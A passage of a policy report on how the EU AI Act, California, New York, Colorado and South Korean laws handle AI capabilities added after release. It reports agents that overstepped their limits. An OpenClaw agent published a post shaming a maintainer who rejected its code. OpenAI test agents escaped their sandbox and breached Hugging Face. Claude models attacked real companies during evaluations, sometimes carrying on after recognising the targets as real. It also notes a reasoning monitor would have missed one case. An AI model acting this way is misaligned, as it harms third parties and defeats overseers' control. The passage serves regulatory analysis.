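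The ban on harmful manipulation is a closer match, since the post was an attempt to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code. But the ban covers techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Shambaugh understood what was happening and did not give in, and the damage was to his reputation.

The rules for models do not help much either, because damage to one person's reputation is not a large-scale risk. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that under the Act, only model providers have to address misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. Nobody had a duty to check what this combination of models, accounts and personality file would do after a rejection.

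Shambaugh found out about the post at once because the agent linked to it in the discussion. But he did not know who was running the agent, and the operator kept it running for six days after the post appeared. A duty on operators would have been difficult to enforce until the operator came forward.

The case involved little new capability. Language models could write a hostile blog post long before 2026. OpenClaw gave the models a way to publish one, and the personality file and lack of supervision probably made it more likely that they would. According to Shambaugh, the file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The developers already knew their models could write critical prose, so they would presumably have learned nothing new from more thorough tests for dangerous capabilities.

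### Break-ins during security tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful, unreleased model. During an internal test, they had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

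OpenAI had received a warning well before this, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. Staff found that agents were getting around the network using a makeshift message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also reached a Modal Labs customer's systems and an account on another, unnamed service.

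OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, which the first search had missed. In all four, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

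| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic found the January run in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | The model recognised the system as real but carried on |
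| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it | The registry's own security removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Other organisations had similar incidents. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions an incident at Meta.

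No downstream developer had fine-tuned these models or built a product on them. In Anthropic's tests, the evaluators had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. The closest comparison in ordinary use is a company that connects a model to a tool without realising how much the tool can access.

In Anthropic's three original cases, the models mostly used basic hacking skills, such as guessing weak passwords or using pages that should have required a login. Opus 4.7 and related models already had these skills, and the faulty setup gave them real targets. OpenAI's case comes closer to an unforeseen capability, because the agents found an unknown flaw and devised their own way to communicate.

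Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mostly to the faulty setup. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued the task recklessly. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. When researchers edited the original run to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

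Anthropic had therefore failed to predict the models' willingness to attack, more than their ability to do so. It had never tested them on an exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within the permitted area. A legal duty to measure hacking ability would not have filled this gap, since Anthropic was already measuring it when the incidents occurred. A duty to look for unexpected behaviour might have filled it, if the testers had thought of the right exercise.

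The high-risk rules do not cover any of this, because a security exercise is not a listed use. The model rules cover both cyber offence and loss of control, but they may not apply to a model still in testing, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. MLex (2026) explains that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test.

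Lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules would have caught the documented cases. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view that the exemption puts testing outside the Act. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases.

The exemption seems weakest for a model that its developer already sells. Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to consider risks from the model's development as well as its use, and it would be odd if that duty lapsed whenever the provider ran another test. The exemption is a much stronger defence for a model that has never been released. The OpenAI case may involve one released model and one unreleased model. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two as unreleased, but MLex describes the models involved simply as unreleased.

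If the model rules did apply, the responsible company would be easy to identify, but it might not know that anything had happened. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic itself took about seven months to find its earliest case, and the duty to report serious incidents would have produced no report during that time.

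European regulators became involved quickly once the incidents were public. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its enforcement powers began two days later. On 9 October, it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on incidents involving loss of control. If companies' answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test a model itself and demand access to its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. These steps could make the next round of tests safer, but they came too late for the organisations whose systems the models had entered.

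Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Monitoring is a less certain safeguard. Anthropic found that its newest live monitors reliably detect this behaviour, but a separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated.

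### A general assistant that ranks job applicants

In Schnurr's example, an employer becomes a high-risk provider by changing a system's purpose. It licenses a general chat assistant, writes a detailed prompt and has the assistant rank job applicants. Unlike the other three cases, this one is hypothetical. Even a real case would not yet show how well the high-risk rules work, because those rules do not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027.

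From that date, the case could meet all five conditions. Annex III lists recruitment, and the employer triggers the duties by choosing that purpose for the tool. The employer is an identifiable company, and it must check that the tool meets the high-risk requirements before using it. If the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, a competent assessment has a good chance of revealing it.

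Even here, the rules have weak points. The employer would assess its own tool, with no outside body involved. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, a separate study required of some users of high-risk systems, does not cover private employment systems. An applicant will know they were rejected but not how the tool ranked everyone else.

Incident reports may not fill the gap. A&O Shearman describes draft Commission guidance whose examples of reportable incidents include discriminatory recruitment software and credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. But the guidance covers only infringements that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale. A biased tool at a firm that hires six people a year might never meet that threshold.

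This version of the case involves no new capability, since it is well known that chat assistants can compare CVs. In a harder version, the assistant's provider replaces the underlying model a year later. The new model is good at inferring from small details in a cover letter that an applicant is pregnant or has a chronic illness, an ability nobody asked for or knew about, and it ranks those applicants lower.

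The Act has a reasonable chance of catching discrimination that appears after an employer replaces the model in a hiring system. The employer must keep monitoring the system, and discrimination is one of the main problems it should look for. Replacing the model might also count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. But if the new model were instead unusually good at getting into applicants' private email accounts, an employer checking for bias would probably not notice unless the agent did so during a test.

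So listing a use lets the law address unforeseen capabilities, but only those that cause the kind of harm the use was listed for.

### What other laws would catch

The AI Act is not the only law that applies. Criminal law, product liability and data protection each cover part of what it misses.

Criminal law fits the espionage campaign best. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally break into information systems without permission, whether or not they use AI. But the law would be hard to enforce in this case, because European prosecutors are unlikely to get a state-sponsored group from China into court.

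The directive's offences require intent, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intended the agents' break-ins at other organisations during tests. If an employee had knowingly done the same thing, prosecutors would have had an obvious case, but an agent cannot be a defendant. Hacking law is therefore least useful when nobody planned the behaviour, though a country could still punish serious carelessness under its own law.

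In the OpenClaw case, the natural remedy is defamation law. Shambaugh, who calls the post defamatory in The Shamblog, would first have to find out who the operator was. The operator might reply that they neither wrote the post nor read it before publication, and a court would have to decide whether setting up the agent and leaving it unsupervised made them responsible.

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI, for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It is therefore too late for all three incidents, but several of its rules are well suited to capabilities that appear after release:

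- A court that decides whether a product is defective must consider its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale.
- Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, is liable as its manufacturer.
- A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if the cause was a software update under its control.

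Unless national law removes the defence, the directive also lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer might argue this about an ability that only one scaffold in a thousand brings out. The claimant could answer that methods for finding such abilities existed and the developer had not used them.

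Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to private property, or the destruction of data they do not use for work. As a company, Hugging Face could not claim, nor could Shambaugh for harm to his reputation. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect many people who share scaffolds.

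The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers much of the hiring case. If an employer's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for applicants, the employer must assess that risk in advance and review the assessment when the risk changes. This review requirement is broader than the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose, because a new capability can alter the risk while the purpose stays the same. But the GDPR requirement covers only risks that arise from the use of personal data.

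The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect people. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Someone who turned a general model into a credit-scoring tool today would therefore face legal duties well before the AI Act's rules on credit begin to apply.

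The GDPR applies less directly to the other cases. If the data that Opus 4.7 took included personal information covered by the GDPR, the company that held it would normally have had to notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours. But that period begins when the company learns of the breach, and a company that had noticed nothing would learn of it only from Anthropic. In the OpenClaw case, an operator based in the EU could hardly have relied on the GDPR's exception for household activities, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that such an exception does not cover publishing personal data to the whole internet. A court would still have to weigh the GDPR claim against freedom of expression.

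Apart from the GDPR's risk assessment, these laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm. The threat of penalties or damages can make companies more careful, but it works poorly on a spy who expects never to be caught or a hobbyist who doesn't know what the agent might do.

### The cases against the five conditions

The table applies the AI Act alone. The hiring column assumes that the high-risk rules are in force.

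| | Espionage campaign | OpenClaw agent | Break-ins during tests | Hiring tool (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Was the capability new?** | Partly; the scaffold combined existing skills into long attacks | No; the agent gained a way to publish | Partly at OpenAI, mostly not at Anthropic | No, unless a later model adds one |
| **1. Does a rule cover the harm?** | Only the model rules | Probably not | Only the model rules | Yes |
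| **2. Does the change trigger a duty?** | Perhaps, depending on the Claude version | No | Disputed, because of the research exemption | Yes |
| **3. Does an identifiable person bear it?** | Anthropic, if its duties had begun | No | The developer, if the rules apply | The employer |
| **4. Would someone find out?** | Yes, from Anthropic's monitoring | Yes, the victim did at once | Sometimes only after months | Probably, if the employer tests for bias |
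| **5. In time to prevent serious harm?** | No, some intrusions had succeeded | No | No | Possibly |

Four cases cannot show how often the Act would fail. Three of them are included because something went wrong and somebody published a detailed account. If a company found a dangerous ability during an assessment and quietly removed it, there would be no incident to study. The selection also leans heavily towards hacking, and the evidence for two of the three real cases comes largely from what the developers chose to disclose about themselves.

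A more serious limitation is that none of the real cases involves a downstream developer giving a model a new ability by fine-tuning it. The espionage group added a scaffold, the OpenClaw operator added accounts and a personality file, and the testers removed safeguards and accidentally supplied an internet connection. The evidence that fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities comes from experiments. Cases of harmful agents built from downloaded weights are also the least likely to be well documented publicly, because the model's original developer has no logs and the person running the agent has strong reasons to keep quiet.

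The cases can support the narrower claim that a list of regulated uses is not enough to deal with whatever AI agents turn out to do. One real case that such a list misses counts as evidence, and the espionage campaign is a fairly good example. The OpenAI break-in may be another, although it happened in the developer's own laboratory. The OpenClaw incident shows a gap in the Act's coverage of agents, but even a law that covered every new capability would have missed it.

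## How do laws outside the EU treat capability added after release?

Outside the EU, the laws aimed at the most dangerous AI abilities mostly don't cover what other people do to a model after release. California and New York regulate companies that train very large models, and neither has a rule for scaffolds. Colorado passed a law under which changing a system could make someone responsible for it, but repealed it before it took effect. South Korea has both a list of risky uses and a compute threshold. The most complete rule on modified models was in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

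### California counts fine-tuning, but mainly for the original developer

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to the definition reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A company that pretrained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then used 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model.

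The law is less clear when a different company does the fine-tuning. If a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it with a millionth as much computing power, the result seems to be a frontier model, since the total is above the threshold. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. The natural reading is that a developer must have used that much itself, so the small firm would have no duties. Otherwise a hobbyist who fine-tuned a large model would have to publish the same reports as the company that trained it.

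Cursor's Composer 2.5 is outside the Californian law on both readings. Its training, including Kimi K2.5's, took an estimated 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the law's threshold. Kimi K2.5 alone took about one-seventeenth of the threshold, so Cloudflare's security agent, which runs on that model, is also outside the law.

SB 53 also has a company-size test, which requires a frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers mostly have to publish only transparency reports. According to the National Law Review, a report is due whenever a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.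 But the law lets each large developer explain in its own framework when a modification is substantial, so the company largely decides which modifications require a report.

California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. A developer that discovers an alarming new ability in a released model would therefore usually have nothing to report until the model caused harm. One category that does not require harm applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category might have covered OpenAI's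 agents, which used a makeshift message board to get around a network, but probably not the break-ins at Anthropic.

California may soon go further. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September order from Governor Gavin Newsom that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and independent testing during training, development and deployment. Testing during deployment could in principle detect abilities that appear after release. These are only recommendations so far, though Newsom has signed a bill that creates a framework for independent organisations that assess models and systems.

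### New York dropped its rule on distilled models

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The original version of New York's AI transparency law had an unusual rule on distillation, the use of a larger model to train a smaller one. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a model distilled from a frontier model would have counted as a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The rule addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, which largely miss abilities copied from a larger model.

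Even so, the rule would have applied to few companies. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the original definition of a "large developer" also required more than $100 million in total computing spending. A start-up whose only computing expense was $6 million for distillation would have created a frontier model without taking on the main duties.

The amended law removed the distillation rule, replaced the spending tests with California's $500 million revenue test, and followed California's definition of a frontier model. A company that uses 10²⁴ operations to distil a very capable model will therefore have no obligations for that model under either state's law.

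New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* calls this materially more aggressive than California's usual 15 days. CSIS also notes that both laws put duties only on model developers. Someone who builds an agent on another company's model therefore has no duty to report an incident, even if they are the first to see it do something dangerous. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

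### Colorado tied responsibility to new risks, then repealed the rule

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated AI by its use in decisions such as hiring and lending. It treated any company that made an "intentional and substantial modification" to a system as a developer. The Act defined this as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination.

Colorado's law applied a test of risk to modifications, which the EU's rule on substantial modification does not. The test had no compute threshold, so a scaffold could meet it as easily as fine-tuning. Like the AI Act, the Colorado law made an exception for planned changes in systems that keep learning.

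The Colorado rule would still have missed many unforeseen abilities. If the hiring tool's new model could infer that an applicant was pregnant, the employer would have become responsible as a developer, provided that ability was reasonably foreseeable. Otherwise, the change would not have met the definition, even if the tool then discriminated. The rule also covered only discrimination risks, so it would not have applied when the bookkeeping firm added its email tool.

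Colorado replaced its AI Act on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law's requirements as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

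A scaffold could bring a product under the new law by changing the product's role in a decision. For example, a bank might use an assistant only to reformat loan files, then give it tools to score them and recommend refusals. The assistant would then influence the lending decision, so the new duties would apply.

### South Korea regulates uses and large models together

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it lists sensitive uses, which it calls "high-impact AI", including hiring, loan screening, medical devices, and the running of energy and drinking-water supplies. Companies that offer AI for these uses must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. As in the EU, the list probably does not cover an agent that can break into a waterworks.

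The Act also has safety duties for the largest systems, and its implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of cumulative training compute. The word "cumulative" suggests that later fine-tuning counts. For a system above the threshold, the company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties are weaker than a requirement to report each incident by a fixed deadline.

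The Korean law is clearer than California's about downstream companies. Its duties apply both to businesses that develop AI and to businesses that use someone else's AI in their own products or services. For high-impact AI, the decree appears to let a downstream business rely on the developer's safety measures unless it significantly changes how the AI functions. Fine-tuning or adding a scaffold might well be such a change. This test seems to track capability more closely than the EU's, but it applies only within the listed uses.

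The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Who should answer for a derivative?

SB 1047 explicitly divided responsibility for modified models. The final bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became its developer if the fine-tuning both used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer was still responsible for the modified copy, which the bill called a "covered model derivative".

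For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's one-third. But the threshold was a fixed number of operations, so the percentage was lower for models trained with more compute. For a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, it would have been 3%.

The bill treated cheap changes very differently from the laws that states later passed. The original developer remained responsible after someone fine-tuned its model for $80 or added a scaffold at no cost. The bill explicitly defined a copy of the model combined with other software as a derivative. The developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. SB 53 has no equivalent rule on derivatives, although a large developer should presumably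 consider in its framework what people could do with a model it releases.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Encode Justice and The Future Society among the bill's supporters. It listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. Much of the wider argument was about derivatives.

Critics argued that the original developer, like the maker of an electric motor, should not have to answer for everything people build with its product. They warned that developers who risked liability for strangers' modified copies might stop publishing weights, and that universities and small companies would then lose models they depend on. They also thought it unfair to blame the original developer when someone else had chosen the dangerous purpose and collected the data for it.

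The original developer is the only party that can prevent a dangerous release. It usually has far more money and expertise than the people who modify its model, and it can often predict the type of modification, if not who will make it. For example, every developer of open weights knows that somebody will fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI showed with gpt-oss that a developer can try the worst modifications itself before release.

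The critics' argument is strongest when a modifier adds something the original developer never had, such as classified data, and weakest when the modifier only removes a safeguard. The standard of reasonable care could have allowed for this difference. But a court would still have had to decide how much testing was reasonable, years after the release and already knowing what harm had occurred, which understandably alarmed developers.

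Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. This was partly an argument for use-case regulation, but the law he signed a year later kept the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

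The table compares the laws and the vetoed bill.

| Law and status | What triggers the duty | Does fine-tuning count? | Does a scaffold count? | Who is responsible? | Must incidents be reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53**, in force | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Yes, in the total | No | The frontier developer, probably only if its own training passes the threshold | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
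| **New York RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | The same thresholds | As in California | No | As in California | Within 72 hours |
| **Colorado 2024 Act**, repealed before it took effect | A risky use, or a deliberate change that creates a foreseeable risk of discrimination | Yes, if it creates that risk | Yes, if it creates that risk | Developers, deployers and whoever makes the change | Discrimination, within 90 days |
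| **Colorado SB 26-189**, from January 2027 | Materially influencing a consequential decision | Only if it changes the tool's role in the decision | Only if it changes the tool's role in the decision | Businesses that supply or use the tool | Duties centre on notices, records and consumer rights |
| **South Korea AI Basic Act**, in force | A listed use, or training of 10²⁶ operations | Yes, in the total; perhaps as a significant change in a listed use | Perhaps, as a significant change in a listed use | Developers and businesses that build on their AI | Must monitor and respond; no fixed deadline for each incident |
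| **California SB 1047**, vetoed | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Yes; large fine-tuning transferred responsibility | Yes, as a derivative | The original developer, or a fine-tuner above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | Within 72 hours |

### How well does 10²⁶ track capability?

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations now misses some of the most capable models. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. SB 53 also counts that training, so the two numbers are comparable.

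Many frontier Claude models are therefore apparently not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since its largest models may exceed the threshold, as another user in the same discussion points out. But the law would not require it to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, even if that model outperformed every competing model. A rival whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. A purely entity-based rule would not have this problem.

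The threshold becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes how better algorithms, data and training techniques let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. If these improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. The level of capability at which the law applies would rise each year without any amendment. California's legislature partly anticipated this in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), where it acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

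California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. These criteria favour definitions based on compute over those based on capability. But checking compute from outside is harder than it looks, since Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high.

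Lowering the threshold would bring in more original developers but, as in the EU, would do little about changes after release that take little compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a newly pretrained model predicts text. Pretraining loss tracks algorithmic progress better than compute does, but Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would also miss an ability that a downstream developer added that way. Measuring such an ability requires testing the finished model or agent.

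### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could override much of this state regulation but had not done so by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge those laws in court, but it cannot repeal them.

Two draft bills in Congress would go further. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI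 laws.

The House draft would probably preempt SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply to companies because they train models. Colorado's new law is more likely to survive because it covers the use of automated tools in decisions about consumers. If Congress passed the draft, states could keep regulating loan decisions, but the rules on models that can hack or help with weapons would depend mainly on what the federal government required of large developers.

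## Should law target uses, models, companies or downstream developers?

Each target leaves a gap. Rules on uses miss capabilities outside the listed sectors, rules on models miss much of what people build around them, and rules on large companies leave out small ones. Rules on downstream developers have to reach thousands of people whom regulators can't identify. Several writers who argue for one target concede its main weakness, so the dispute is largely about which gap matters most and what else could fill it.

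### Regulating uses

No single law governs how companies build computers, but someone who commits a crime with one is liable. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) argues that AI law should follow the same pattern.

Howard (2023) makes an earlier and fuller case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that a trained model only turns numbers into other numbers, so it can't hurt anyone until someone connects it to something. In his view, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device is harmless, so the only way to prevent misuse of a model is to keep it from the public and offer a restricted service instead. Anyone who holds the full model, including anyone who steals it, then has an enormous advantage over everyone else. Howard fears that concentration of power more than misuse, and thinks it may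 be impossible to undo. In a later statement that Willison (2024) quotes, he says regulators should concentrate on risky uses in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful version of the argument. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening raise similar worries about fairness, so one set of rules can suit them all. A general-purpose model can also be used to write children's stories and computer code, which raise worries that have little in common. A rule for the model can refer only to what all its uses share, such as its size or training compute, and these are poor guides to any particular harm.

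Technical definitions also encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues cite EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals or radiation, which may be just as risky.

As an alternative, they want regulators to go well beyond a list of sectors and study the whole "risk chain", meaning the steps between an intention and a harm. For a biological weapon, someone has to turn an idea into data such as a genome, make a live organism from the data, then grow, test and release it. Each step requires knowledge, money, materials or a laboratory. Regulators should work out which of these requirements existing laws rely on as barriers, and whether AI weakens them by merging steps, finding substitutes for controlled materials or speeding up the work.

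This could prevent some harm from unforeseen capabilities even if nobody knows about the model. If a fine-tuned model makes it easier to design a virus, a company that sells synthetic DNA can still refuse the order.

But a hacking agent needs only a computer and a connection. The bookkeeping firm's accidental impersonator needs an email account, and the pensioners' bank is probably the last barrier before they lose their money. Malicious users will not register their activities, so regulating use mostly helps to punish them afterwards.

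Some dangers also don't belong to any sector. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive people would form during training, where users can't see it, and that the users might be the victims. Howard's claim that developing a model harms nobody is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. He could answer that giving a model tools is already a use, but he wants to regulate particular sectors, and a developer's own tests fall outside them.

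Wang and colleagues accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort if three things are true:

- Rules on uses would be impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

They give engineered pandemics and loss of control over advanced AI as examples of catastrophic harm that may justify such rules. Annex III of the AI Act covers neither, so on some of the most worrying capabilities, these defenders of use-based rules hold a position close to that of their opponents.

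Rules on uses can also be burdensome. HB 1709, a bill Texas considered in 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business could have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post.

### Regulating models

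Model rules appeal mainly because they can apply before release, while the original developer can still change or withhold the model. Some proposals would act even earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a compute threshold that can trigger a risk assessment before training starts.

Few supporters of rules on models want them to replace rules on uses. Britain relies on sector regulators to deal with AI at the point of use. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks this works for some issues but also wants compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) also recommends rules for frontier models that complement rules on uses.

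The main objection is that capability also comes from outside the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold:

- fine-tune a smaller model
- reuse components of existing models
- expand a model
- spend unusually heavily on inference

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with two models, neither very dangerous alone. One is a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological threats, and the other is a much weaker model that has it. Connecting them could create a serious risk that separate tests of each model would miss.

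They also doubt that anyone can define training compute well for long. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer should count a failed run twice if it restarts from a saved copy. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a model that needs far less compute because it uses a more efficient design discovered by a regulated model. A law could refer directly to dangerous capabilities instead, but then developers would have a reason not to look for them.

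Tests of general models are also less reliable than tests of narrow ones. Wang and colleagues explain that a credit-scoring system has one task, a known range of inputs and past outcomes to check its answers against. A general model has no single task, and its results depend heavily on how someone later prompts or fine-tunes it.

These are strong objections to using compute to decide who has duties, but weaker objections to giving the original developer any duties. The developer can still test likely modifications before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Goemans and colleagues argue that capability increasingly comes from outside the base model, but they still want to keep rules on models and add other kinds.

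### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should supervise an AI developer as a whole company once its spending on AI research is high enough, because they see it as more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal controls fail, whereas a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does next.

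Company rules can cover matters outside the model itself, such as how well a developer vets its staff or guards its algorithms. They also avoid the problem of deciding when a modified model counts as new. Under one proposal in the paper, a large developer would regularly disclose any major new capabilities it had found in the models and systems it was training, storing or deploying. It would also disclose major decisions likely to increase capability substantially. A new scaffold could trigger these disclosures as easily as a training run could.

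Such rules could also reach agents that a company uses only internally. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht gives this as a reason to prefer rules on companies and other inputs, since product rules apply only once there is a product.

A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

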